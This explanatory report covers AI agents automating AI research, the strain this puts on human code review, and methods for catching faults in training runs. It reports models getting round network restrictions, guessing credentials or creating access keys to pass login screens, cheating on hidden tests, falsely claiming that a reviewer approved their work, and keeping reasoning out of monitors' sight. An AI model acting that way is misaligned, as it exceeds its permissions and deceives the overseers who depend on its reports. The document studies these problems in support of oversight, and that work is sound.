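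Other comparisons carry over less exactly from small models to large ones. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) ranked seven fine-tuning recipes on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and again on one with 7 billion. The top two recipes swapped places, and the other five also changed rank. Hugging Face finds that a team can safely rule out a change for a large model if it hurts a small one, but a change that helps the small model needs more evidence. Despite its ablations, Hugging Face had to restart its main run after a trillion tokens because of an unexpected scaling problem.

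Comparisons between small models are even less informative about a behaviour that appears only in large models, because the small variants never show it. A comparison can also explain a behaviour only if somebody measures it in both models. Developers who save the variants they reject can test them when a new problem is found, which takes much less compute than training them again. AI agents now launch experiments too, so there will be many more variants to keep track of.

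## What happens when experiments run faster than people can review them

Testing a change to a training recipe used to take a researcher a lot of time. Researchers had to write the code, start the run, fix it when it crashed and interpret the results, so they generally knew what was in the experiment. At the leading companies, AI agents now do much of this work. An agent is a language model that can run code and use other tools, often for hours at a time. Agents can produce code and results much faster than people can check them.

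### The automated research loop

Suppose a researcher wants a small model to reach a lower loss with the same amount of computation. They give an agent the training code, a computing budget and a test for deciding whether a change helped. The agent reads the code and the results of earlier runs, then proposes a change, such as lowering the learning rate sooner. It edits the code, launches a run and fixes any crashes. When the run ends, the agent compares the loss with the best result so far, keeps or discards the change, logs the result and proposes another change. If each run takes ten minutes, one agent can do 144 in a day, and the researcher may run several agents in parallel.

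This can happen outside big companies too. Bodkin and colleagues cite a public project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which agents run the loop on a single GPU and nobody reviews the intermediate work.

The researcher sets the goal and usually looks at the winning change and the agent's summary. Everything in between leaves a record, but nobody has to read it. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), staff there still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning makes up very little of what the agents write. But between January and August 2026, the company's researchers used agents more for every kind of research work, notably technical help and monitoring runs. So the people making these decisions get more of their information about the runs from agents.

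A summary of the winning changes can mislead even if everything in it is true, because some winners are just lucky, as happens when a team picks the best of many variants. If an agent tries 200 useless changes and keeps any that beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations of the noise, four or five will pass. Someone who sees only those winners, and not all 200 scores, can't tell that luck would produce about that many and will think the agent made real progress.

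Anthropic has published the best-known example of agents running a whole research project. In April 2026, it gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score has a floor, which is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and a ceiling, which is how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers:

share of gap recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

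Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents recovered 97% over a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. If the floor were 60 and the ceiling 80, the researchers would have reached 64.6 and the agents 79.4. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with each other.

The comparison makes the agents look somewhat better than they were. They worked 800 hours, ten times the combined total of two people working 40 hours each. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, which is often the hardest part. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, possibly because 800 hours of trial and error against a fixed score gave the agents many chances to find methods that suited one small set-up. This problem wasn't visible in the 97% score and only appeared in a further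 test.

### What the companies report

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how much of their research they have automated. The figures all point in the same direction, but most measure activity.

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This figure counts lines of production code that the company can trace to Claude. It is probably an underestimate, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines are auto-generated. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more if scripts and experimental code are included.

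The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR had already criticised an earlier staff survey, used in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, for its small sample and its framing, and noticed that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no".

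By August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, according to company figures that Bodkin and colleagues cite. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the supervisor can do this without understanding the work.

In mid-August, agents at OpenAI ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. OpenAI adds up the time agents spend running and divides it into eight-hour days, so four agents running side by side from nine to five count as four workdays. The ratio doesn't measure how much the agents got done, and its human side counts everyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Still, it rose quickly, and before June the agents' total running time was less than the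 staff's working time. At 3.1 to 1, a person who spent all day reviewing agents' work would have about 19 minutes for each hour of it.

In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. The company notes that its computing power grew a lot over the same period, so agents may not account for all of the increase.

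None of this shows how much faster the models themselves are improving, and Anthropic has had trouble working that out. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version gave a less certain estimate, centered just under two times, and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR read the private version and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

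METR then spent 11 weeks studying AI R&D acceleration at Anthropic. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica (2026) lists the main limits of this work in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic said the details could help competitors.

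The doubling matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, if automation plausibly explains the increase (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold.

If code per engineer has grown eightfold and progress has doubled, reviewers have at least four times as much code to read for the same amount of progress. This estimate is very rough because the two figures have different baselines, but it suggests that the amount of material to review is growing much faster than the models are improving.

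### Code review in open-source projects

Neither company publishes how much of this code people read. The best public evidence on whether reviewers are keeping up comes from open-source software. Bodkin and colleagues studied pull requests, proposed code changes that others can review before they are merged into a project. Their sample covers 224 organisations that work on AI, with more than 2,000 code repositories and between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when their methods found no AI-written pull requests, with the three quarters up to June 2026.

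By the end, regular contributors were submitting a median of 183% more code. The share of pull requests reviewed by another person stayed at about 80% for changes with no detected AI use. It was usually about 8 points lower for changes with detected AI use, but that gap disappears when each contributor is weighted equally.

By June 2026, human reviewers were writing fewer comments per thousand lines of code than in early 2024. The rate had fallen to 36% of its earlier level for changes with detected AI use and 46% for the rest. A formal review on GitHub, the site that hosts these projects, can be a single click to approve, so the review rate could hold steady at 80% even if people read the code much less carefully.

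The lower comment rate doesn't necessarily mean reviewers have become lazier. If someone who used to leave 3 comments on a 100-line change now leaves 6 on a 400-line change, they write twice as many comments, but the rate per thousand lines falls from 30 to 15. Something like this may have happened here, because code per regular contributor nearly tripled while the comment rate roughly halved. The code may also need fewer review comments than it used to, or AI tools may catch the small mistakes before a person looks.

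The clearest drop in reviewing was for 42 accounts that had at least 300 changes merged in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and fewer than 30% in the later period. In repositories that were active throughout, the later figure was about 40%, so part of the drop comes from a change in which projects the sample includes. These accounts are probably the closest thing in the study to a company running large numbers of agents, although Bodkin and colleagues picked them by volume, not by evidence of AI use.

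Only 17% of pull requests had traceable AI use by the end of the study. The real share must be higher, because contributors can write code with AI and leave no trace. Some of the changes counted as "non-AI" therefore came from AI, which makes the study's comparisons less precise. Open-source projects also differ from frontier companies, which have paid reviewers and much more at stake.

Fewer review comments may not matter if the code still works. Suppose a firm's developers doubled their output with AI, and the firm still reverted (undid) the same share of changes. If the extra code were much worse, or review had collapsed, that share should have risen.

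An unchanged share of reverts would be less reassuring about research than about ordinary software, because people only revert a change after they notice that something is wrong with it. The code that showed the models' reasoning to Anthropic's graders kept returning normal-looking scores while the company trained at least three models. Until someone noticed the problem, any study of reverts would have counted that code as a success. With twice as many changes, the same share of reverts also means twice as many bad changes that had to be removed.

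### The review backlog

Suppose a team used to review everything it produced. Its output then grows eightfold while its capacity for review only doubles:

reviewed share = 2 ÷ 8 = 1/4

If agents increase a team's output from 100 changes a day to 800, and the team reviews 200 a day, the backlog of unreviewed changes grows by 600 a day and reaches 12,000 after 20 working days. Clearing it at the same review rate would take another 60 working days, even if the agents stopped making changes.

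No real team would let unreviewed changes pile up like that. It can review each change less thoroughly, merge some changes with no human review, or make the agents wait for the reviewers, which gives up much of the speed. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck there. The company now also has Claude read every proposed change. Anthropic tested this automated review on bugs that had caused past incidents on its website, claude.ai. Human engineers had missed all of those bugs, and the automated review would have caught about a third of them.

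As agents get better, the temptation to cut back on human review grows. Suppose a change takes five hours, four to write and test and one to review. If agents write and test it eight times faster, that work takes half an hour and the whole change takes an hour and a half. Review has gone from 20% of the time to 67%. Even infinitely fast agents couldn't get the total below an hour, so the only way to go much faster is to spend less time reviewing. The parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole, which engineers call Amdahl's law.

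A backlog does more harm in research than in most other work, because experiments build on earlier experiments. Suppose an agent introduces a mistake into the code that scores results, and a reviewer gets to it 15 working days later. At 40 experiments a day, 600 results may depend on the mistake. Some of those results will have determined the data or learning rate for the next round. Correcting the code is easy, but someone also has to work out which decisions the mistake changed.

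People can sometimes check changes by measuring their effect instead of reading them. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's software interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. Reading the fixes at half an hour each would take ten weeks, but the engineer could check most of what mattered by counting the errors before and after. That count wouldn't show whether one of the fixes had broken something else.

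### Loss of skill

So far the problem is one of time. It gets worse if the reviewers are also losing the ability to understand what they review.

The most direct evidence comes from experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), which Bodkin and colleagues describe. Software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. On average, they weren't significantly faster. Because the developers were assigned at random, the AI help very likely caused the weaker understanding and skills.

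But the experiments tested people learning something new. A researcher with ten years of experience who hands over a familiar task might lose little, at least at first. New staff are probably the bigger worry, because they may never do enough of the work themselves to learn to recognize a suspicious result.

Accounts from inside the companies suggest that experienced people are losing track of the work too. Daniel Selsam has worked at OpenAI for almost five years and helped develop the methods that train models to reason step by step. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (Selsam, 2026), he writes that researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models drive. He adds that he barely looks at raw code anymore, in a passage that Bodkin and colleagues quote. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, wrote that staff have little choice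 but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another produced. Roon thought people were still reading the code "1-1.5 generations ago". An Anthropic employee said of days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

These are a few people's impressions, and Selsam was writing to warn about the dangers of AI, but he is careful about how far automation has gone. He says that coding has sped up dramatically but that other work still holds research back: designing and interpreting ambiguous experiments, deciding what to scale up, and waiting for large runs. He sees no clear trend in any of these. Researchers most need to know exactly what the code did when they are interpreting an ambiguous experiment.

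The companies' own measures don't show whether staff still understand the work. OpenAI found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That suggests they are paying attention, but Bodkin and colleagues note that someone can step in because the output looks wrong without understanding the code.

Over the past year, Anthropic staff have corrected Claude or taken over from it less and less often, even on the hardest tasks. Anthropic reads this as a sign that Claude's work is improving, and it surely is. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. But another copy of Claude decides whether a session counts as a success, based on whether the agent clearly succeeded without needing corrections. If users became less able to spot mistakes, they would also make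 fewer corrections, and some failures could be counted as successes.

Agents are also replacing conversations between colleagues. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance has fallen in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal help channel have also declined. OpenAI counts this as removing a bottleneck, which is fair, since researchers had to wait for office hours. But someone who helps five researchers with the same odd problem can see that it's one problem, and perhaps nobody will notice this if five agents each find a workaround instead. In the summer of 2026, different people at OpenAI saw signs of the agents' message board weeks before anyone connected them. Fewer conversations would make that kind of failure more likely.

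### Managers never read everything either

If researchers are becoming managers of agents, they can presumably manage them the way the head of a large research group manages people. Group heads don't read all of their group's code. They set goals, read summaries, ask questions and look closely when something seems off, and organisations have long produced reliable work this way.

The reply is right that one person doesn't need to understand everything. Even Bodkin and colleagues, who want outside auditors to test what staff understand, ask only that somebody responsible can explain each key part of a piece of work.

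When people wrote the code, a manager who was puzzled by a result could normally find the person who ran the experiment and ask why they had dropped one dataset or changed a threshold. That person might have forgotten or be covering something up, but they had once understood the work. If an agent did the work and a person approved it from a summary, there may be no human to ask. The manager can ask an agent, but unless it has the original transcript, it has to reconstruct the reasons from the code, and the reconstruction may be plausible but wrong.

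A manager with 50 human staff also benefits from their differences. The staff trained in different places and make different mistakes, and one will often notice what another has missed. Fifty copies of one model probably miss many of the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a result is right.

How well agents work without close supervision depends heavily on the task. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI model while passing fixed correctness checks. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was making the code about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. If the checks are sound, people don't need to review the hundreds of failed attempts.

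Judgement is harder to delegate to a model. Anthropic took 129 moments from research sessions where a person had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude models, including Mythos Preview, the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the person's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, where the person's next move was already strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Researchers can't make those strong moves if they have stopped following the work closely.

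Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, describes a coming stage in which people run hundreds or thousands of agents and "monitor by exception", looking only when something stands out. This works when faults cause alarms, crashes or bad scores. OpenAI's goblins caused none of these for months, so a researcher monitoring by exception would have had no reason to look.

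## Checking a sample and letting AI read the rest

Researchers can look for faults that set off no alarm by reading a random sample of episodes, or by having a language model read far more episodes than people could.

### How many episodes to read

Sampling episodes works like sampling documents from a corpus. If a fault affects a fraction *p* of a run's episodes, the chance that *n* random ones include at least one faulty episode is

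1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Anthropic's accidental grading of reasoning affected about 8% of episodes. At that rate, a sample of 36 has a 95% chance of including a case, and a sample of 100 has a 99.98% chance. The company's earlier error of the same kind affected fewer than 0.01% of samples. At 0.01%, a sample of 100 has only a 1% chance of including a case. A 95% chance requires about 30,000 episodes, which would take one person two and a half years of work to read at ten minutes each.

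The reader also has to recognise the fault. If they recognise each case with probability *r*, then *p* × *r* replaces *p* in the formula. With *p* = 8% and *r* = 10%, the chance that a sample of 100 reveals the fault drops to 55%. Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that each case gives the reader an independent chance to recognise the fault. A reader who doesn't know that graders shouldn't see the reasoning will probably pass all eight or so faulty episodes.

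Choosing where to sample can save a lot of reading. Suppose a run has 1,000 environments of equal size, and one of them always sends the wrong text to its grader. A random sample of 1,000 episodes has a 37% chance of missing that environment. Reading one episode from each environment takes no more work and is certain to include it. But if a fault appears only when the model happens to find a rare trick, one episode per environment probably won't show it.

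The same goes for stages of training. If a fault affects 0.01% of all episodes but every case falls in the last 1% of training, then 1% of the episodes in that stretch are faulty, and a sample of about 300 from it has a 95% chance of including a faulty one. Redwood Research suggests aiming some audits at the parts of training that influence the model most, and thinks Anthropic's smaller error could plausibly have affected behaviour because it came so late. Anyone estimating an overall rate from a sample weighted towards the end has to correct for the weighting.

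### How an AI reviewer works

Reading even one episode can take a long time. A single agent transcript can have hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to *Analyzing long agent transcripts* by Transluce, a research lab that builds software for studying AI systems. The paper introduces one such tool, called Docent.

To use an AI reviewer, developers first write a rubric describing what it should look for. Rubrics need exceptions. For example, one rubric in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 covers "grader awareness", meaning that the model under review reasons about whatever will score its attempt. The rubric excludes episodes whose instructions describe the grading, because the model can be expected to mention grading in those episodes.

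Software then sends the rubric and a transcript to the reviewing model, which returns a score or a yes-or-no answer. If a transcript is very long, the model can summarise it in pieces, then summarise the summaries and score the result. This saves a lot of reading, but two rounds of summarising may leave out a single odd line.

Next, the software converts a short description of each suspicious transcript into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and groups the transcripts whose numbers are close. People read a few transcripts from each group to check whether they were flagged correctly. They usually find that the rubric was too vague, so they rewrite it and run the review again.

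Docent supports this whole loop. According to Transluce's documentation, people can label particular transcripts and use the tool to help turn a vague idea such as "cheating" into a detailed procedure that a model can apply reliably. They can also ask Docent's agent open questions, such as why their own agent keeps failing a benchmark.

*Hodoscope* describes a tool that lets people, rather than a model, decide whether an episode counts as reward hacking. This is useful when nobody knows yet what to look for. The tool displays agents' actions as points, and a person can click any point to read the action and move forwards or backwards through the transcript. But software places the points, which influences what people notice.

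### False alarms

Suppose a run has a million episodes and 100 of them are bad. An AI reviewer catches 95% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

real cases flagged: 95% × 100 = 95

false alarms: 1% × 999,900 = 9,999

share of flags that are real: 95 ÷ 10,094 ≈ 0.9%

So a reviewer that sounds very accurate is wrong about 99 of every 100 episodes it flags. One person would need about ten months to read all the flagged episodes at ten minutes each.

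This problem arises because bad episodes are rare. If 8% of the million were bad, the same reviewer would flag 76,000 bad episodes and 9,200 good ones, so 89% of its flags would be right. AI review therefore looks much more reliable on common faults, which people would have found anyway by checking a small random sample.

Developers can make the reviewer stricter about what it flags. If it catches only half the bad episodes but wrongly flags only 0.01% of the others, people get 50 real cases among 150 flags. That works for someone who wants examples to study, but not for someone who needs to find every case. Anthropic's classifier for episodes in which the model lies about its own work takes this approach and flags only clear-cut cases.

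A second reviewer can also check the first one's flags. If it were just as accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, it would leave about 90 real cases and 100 false alarms. But if the second reviewer is the same model with the same rubric, it will repeat many of the first one's mistakes, and far more than 100 false alarms will remain.

How much grouping helps depends on how similar the bad episodes are. Suppose the software sorts the 10,094 flags into 100 groups and people read five from each, or 500 in all, which takes about two weeks. If all 95 bad episodes use the same trick, they may form their own group, and reading five of them will expose the trick. If the bad episodes are all different and spread across the groups, the 500 readings will include only about five of them.

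### What AI reviewers have found in training

In March 2025, OpenAI described using GPT-4o, with only a suitable prompt, to monitor a stronger reasoning model during training. The stronger model had to complete partly written software so that it passed a set of tests, and GPT-4o read its reasoning, actions and final answers. The stronger model discovered two hacks that worked in nearly all the training environments, and each caused a large spike in the rate of episodes GPT-4o flagged. The rate fell again after staff noticed the spikes and fixed the bugs behind them.

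Those hacks were common enough that people reading a small sample might have found them too. Reviews of Claude models in 2026 have found much rarer behaviour. In April, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from much of Mythos Preview's training. Claude Opus 4.6 summarised them and scored each summary for surprising or worrying behaviour, and several researchers read the summaries and related transcripts. The researchers found that the model sometimes got around network restrictions to download data that let it shortcut a task. It tried this in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. Someone reading 100 random episodes would have had about a 5% chance of seeing an attempt.

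The review might still have missed the fault that exposed the model's reasoning to graders in the same run. Its summaries covered the model's behaviour, but the fault was in the text the grader received, and a transcript can look ordinary even when that text includes something it shouldn't.

Anthropic reports from a smaller review, covering tens of thousands of Claude Sonnet 5 transcripts, that stray characters from other writing systems became more common in the model's reasoning as training went on, as did made-up information. In one episode, the task was to look up the price of three water heaters and reply with only a number. The model had no way to look anything up, so it went through several guesses in its reasoning and answered $8,400.

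For Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic sampled episodes at every training step and had Opus 4.8 check whether the model had tried to cheat by getting answers or hidden tests from outside the task, and whether this had earned a reward. On a large family of coding environments, Opus 4.8 found rewarded cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Attempts were far more common. In the environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with the most recent of those models, Opus 4.8 flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of each model's episodes, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate.

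The 0.06% figure also limits how common false alarms could have been. If the reviewer had wrongly flagged 1% of good episodes, it would have reported a rate of at least about 1%. The reviewer could still be missing cases, so a fall in the rate from one model to the next may mean that Mythos 5.1 cheats less, or that it cheats in ways that Opus 4.8, an older model, is worse at spotting.

In the same run, people found an important fault by reading transcripts themselves. Some environments gave the model a computer task that opened with a login screen, but the instructions didn't include the right username and password. Training rewarded the model for guessing common ones, or for more drastic steps such as creating new access keys. Anthropic then built a test with a similar login screen. In every attempt, all its production models tried to get past the screen by looking for or guessing credentials.

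Anthropic says that AI classifiers often can't tell whether something counts as a hack in these environments, because the tasks are so complicated. After people spotted the login problem, the company audited every computer-use environment in the mix. It concluded that about half of them encouraged hacking or made it easy, and removed those from future runs until it could improve them. Earlier checks had used weaker models that couldn't find some of the hacks, and nobody had rechecked old environments after the checks improved. Anthropic has since found that weaker models can find more of these hacks if they get much more computation and better instructions.

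A good reason to keep people reading some raw transcripts is that they can notice problems that no rubric mentions. For example, a person who sees a model trying "admin123" on a login screen can realise that the environment is broken.

### Changing what the grader should ignore

To test whether the scoring system accidentally grades a model's reasoning, software can change only the reasoning in a finished episode and run both versions through the whole system. If the grader never receives the reasoning, the change can't affect the score.

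When the grader is a fixed program, a single changed score shows a problem. A model grader may give slightly different scores to the same text, so the software must also score the unchanged episode more than once to measure that variation. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and repeated scores of the same text vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of about 0.14. Over 800 episodes, the average difference has a standard error of 0.14/√800, or about 0.005, so an average shift of 0.01 would be two standard errors, just large enough to distinguish from random variation.

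The software can run this test on a few episodes from every environment before training starts, as long as some model has already attempted the tasks. Redwood Research estimates that it should have taken someone a few hours to notice the 8% fault when it first appeared, and about two weeks to build a process that catches such faults fairly reliably. These are guesses from outside the company, but they seem reasonable for a test this simple.

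The replacement text determines what the test can detect. A grader might ignore most reasoning but mark down an episode in which the model mentions wanting power. To detect this, the tester has to insert a sentence about wanting power and compare the scores, because swapping one harmless passage for another wouldn't reveal it. Looking at individual score differences as well as the average also helps, because increases in some scores can cancel out decreases in others.

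The method works for more than reasoning. OpenAI's staff compared existing answers with and without goblins, but those answers may also have differed in other ways. They could also have replaced "goblin" with a plainer word in the same answers and rescored them, which would have directly measured how much the word affected the reward.

Someone still has to think of what to change. Nobody would have tried replacing "goblin" before suspecting that the word mattered. The test also can't show that a grader misjudges something it is supposed to read, such as a wrong answer that sounds confident.

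### Reasoning that stays out of sight

In OpenAI's 2025 experiments, AI reviewers caught far more hacks when they could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions. A hack buried in thousands of lines of code may look like an innocent change, but it is hard to miss if the model wrote "Let's hack" beforehand.

This advantage may not last. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor models are weakening, as newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about six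 minutes.

Many reward hacks need much less reasoning than a competition problem. A model that can do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics without writing out its reasoning can presumably also decide to skip a failing test without writing that down.

In AISI's tests, recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when explicitly told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. This makes reasoning with nothing suspicious in it weaker evidence of good behaviour than it was in 2025. AISI gives no figures for how often models leave content out in normal use, so the results don't show that models are hiding things from reviewers.

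### Trusting a reviewer that people can't fully check

A person can check an AI reviewer's flag by opening the transcript, but this works less well if they rely on the model's own account of what it did. In a tentative forum post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes an automatic grader that marked some of Claude Fable 5.2's attempts as cheating. When peralice skimmed the attempts, the model's explanations made the flags look like grader errors. A closer look showed that the flags were right, because the numbers in the model's explanations differed slightly, but importantly, from those in its code.

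Such accounts also occur outside artificial tests. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2% of them. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

The episodes that the reviewer didn't flag are much harder to check. In the example with a million episodes, the reviewer misses five bad ones among about 990,000 unflagged episodes. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of the five, people would have to read about 45% of the unflagged episodes. At ten minutes each, that would take one person 37 years.

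A less laborious way to estimate an AI reviewer's detection rate is to mix known bad transcripts in with the others and count how many it flags. If it flags 95 out of 100, its true detection rate for cases like these is probably between 89% and 98%. Developers could do this with METR's *MALT* (2025), a collection of transcripts. It includes 103 unprompted examples of models bypassing or ignoring a task's constraints, and a large set of confirmed good runs for measuring false alarms. METR found the unprompted examples through people's labels, keyword searches and investigations of odd scores. Tricks that all three methods missed aren't in the collection, so a high score on MALT can't show that a reviewer would catch them.

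Comparing the findings of two different reviewers gives a rough idea of how many cases both have missed. Suppose the first finds 60 real cases, the second finds 50, and 40 of these are the same. The second reviewer found two-thirds of the first one's cases. If its 50 cases are also two-thirds of all the real cases, there are 75 in total. The two reviewers have found 70 between them, so they have missed about five.

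This estimate assumes that a case one reviewer misses is no harder than any other case for the second reviewer to catch. Two models from the same company probably have similar training and similar blind spots, so the real number of missed cases could be much larger. Reviewers may also favour output from related models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them. Removing the name should reduce this bias, but it won't change the reviewer's blind spots.

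Detection rates also depend heavily on how hard the cases are. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested research records in which an expert had deliberately planted flaws. They found that a single human audit fully identified 17% of the flaws on average, compared with 32% for the best model.

A reviewer with a low detection rate can still be worth running, because the faults it finds are real and someone can fix them. But when it finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that the environment has no faults. Suppose an environment has a 10% chance of having a serious fault before review. If the reviewer catches 95% of such faults and reports nothing, the chance falls to about 0.6%. If it catches a third of them and reports nothing, the chance falls only to about 7%.

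## Tracing a behaviour back to the data that caused it

When a review turns up an unwanted behaviour, developers want to know which training examples caused it. Methods for estimating this go by the name of training data attribution. They start with a measurement *f* of the model, such as its loss on a particular answer. For a model trained on the dataset *D*, the question about a set of examples *S* is then

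effect of removing *S* = *f*(model trained on *D* without *S*) − *f*(model trained on *D*)

The developers have the model trained on *D*. They don't know what the model trained without *S* would have done.

### Training again without the data

The most direct way to find out is to train that other model, and researchers check cheaper methods against the result. But at $2.75 million per run, the cost of Olmo 3, testing 1,000 suspicious documents one at a time would take $2.75 billion. If a single document were responsible, the team could find it in about ten runs by removing half of the suspects, retraining, and repeatedly halving whichever group contained it. That fails if two documents would each have been enough to cause the behaviour, because the behaviour remains when only one is removed.

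Randomness in training also complicates the comparison. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) distinguishes between how a new model would turn out on average without some data and how one specific model would have turned out without it, if that model had started from the same parameters and seen the remaining data in the same order. Developers planning their next model mostly care about the average, while someone investigating a model already in use needs to know about that specific model.

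### Influence functions

Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate the effect without retraining. Koh and Liang brought them to neural networks in 2017, in the same work as the image experiments described earlier. The idea is to imagine giving one training example slightly more weight, then calculate how the trained parameters would move and what that would do to the output. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the standard formula, which with *f* as the measurement is

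influence of *z* on *f* = −∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ × *H*⁻¹ × ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*)

- *θ* stands for the trained model's parameters and *z* for the training example.
- ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*) is the gradient of the example's loss. It shows how the example pulls on each parameter.
- *H* is the curvature matrix, or Hessian, which describes how sharply the training loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Its inverse, *H*⁻¹, converts a pull into a movement. The same pull moves the parameters further where the loss is flat.
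- ∇*f*(*θ*) is the gradient of the output's loss, which shows how much that loss changes as each parameter moves. The ᵀ means that matching entries are multiplied and added up.
- The minus sign is there because training moves parameters against the gradient.

The toy model with one parameter *w* is small enough to work through by hand. Its ten training examples all have the input 1, and their answers average 4, so the total squared error is lowest at *w* = 4. One of the examples has the answer 8.5. How does it affect the model's answer to a test question with the input 1 and the correct answer 2?

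gradient of the test loss: 2 × (4 − 2) = 4

curvature: 10 examples × 2 = 20

gradient of the example's loss: 2 × (4 − 8.5) = −9

influence: −4 × (1/20) × (−9) = 1.8

The influence is positive, so giving the example more weight raises the test loss. Removing it should lower the test loss by 1.8, from 4 to 2.2. Retraining on the other nine examples gives *w* = 3.5 and a test loss of 2.25, so the estimate is close. With 1,000 training examples, the curvature would be 2,000 and the influence only 0.018.

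The formula works well here because the loss is shaped like a simple bowl and training reaches the bottom. A language model's loss has a far more complicated shape, and training usually stops before reaching a minimum, so the formula isn't guaranteed to work well for language models.

### Scaling up to language models

For a model with 7 billion parameters, *H* has 4.9 × 10^19 entries and would take up about 98 million terabytes at two bytes each. Anthropic's *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) avoided this by using an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer of the network separately and builds the layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces about 280 trillion entries with about 50 million.

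This study was the first to use influence functions on language models with 810 million parameters or more. Because it covered pretrained models, its results could suggest which text had enabled a model to produce a response, but not why the finished assistant preferred that response to another. The researchers also checked their estimates against a mathematical substitute for retraining.

A stricter test is to remove many random portions of the data, retrain the model without each one, and see whether the method ranked the resulting changes correctly. The result, called the linear datamodeling score, is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for guessing. When Ilyas and Engstrom ran this test on a 2-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to follow instructions, removing 1% of the data at a time, EK-FAC and another leading approximation did no better than guessing.

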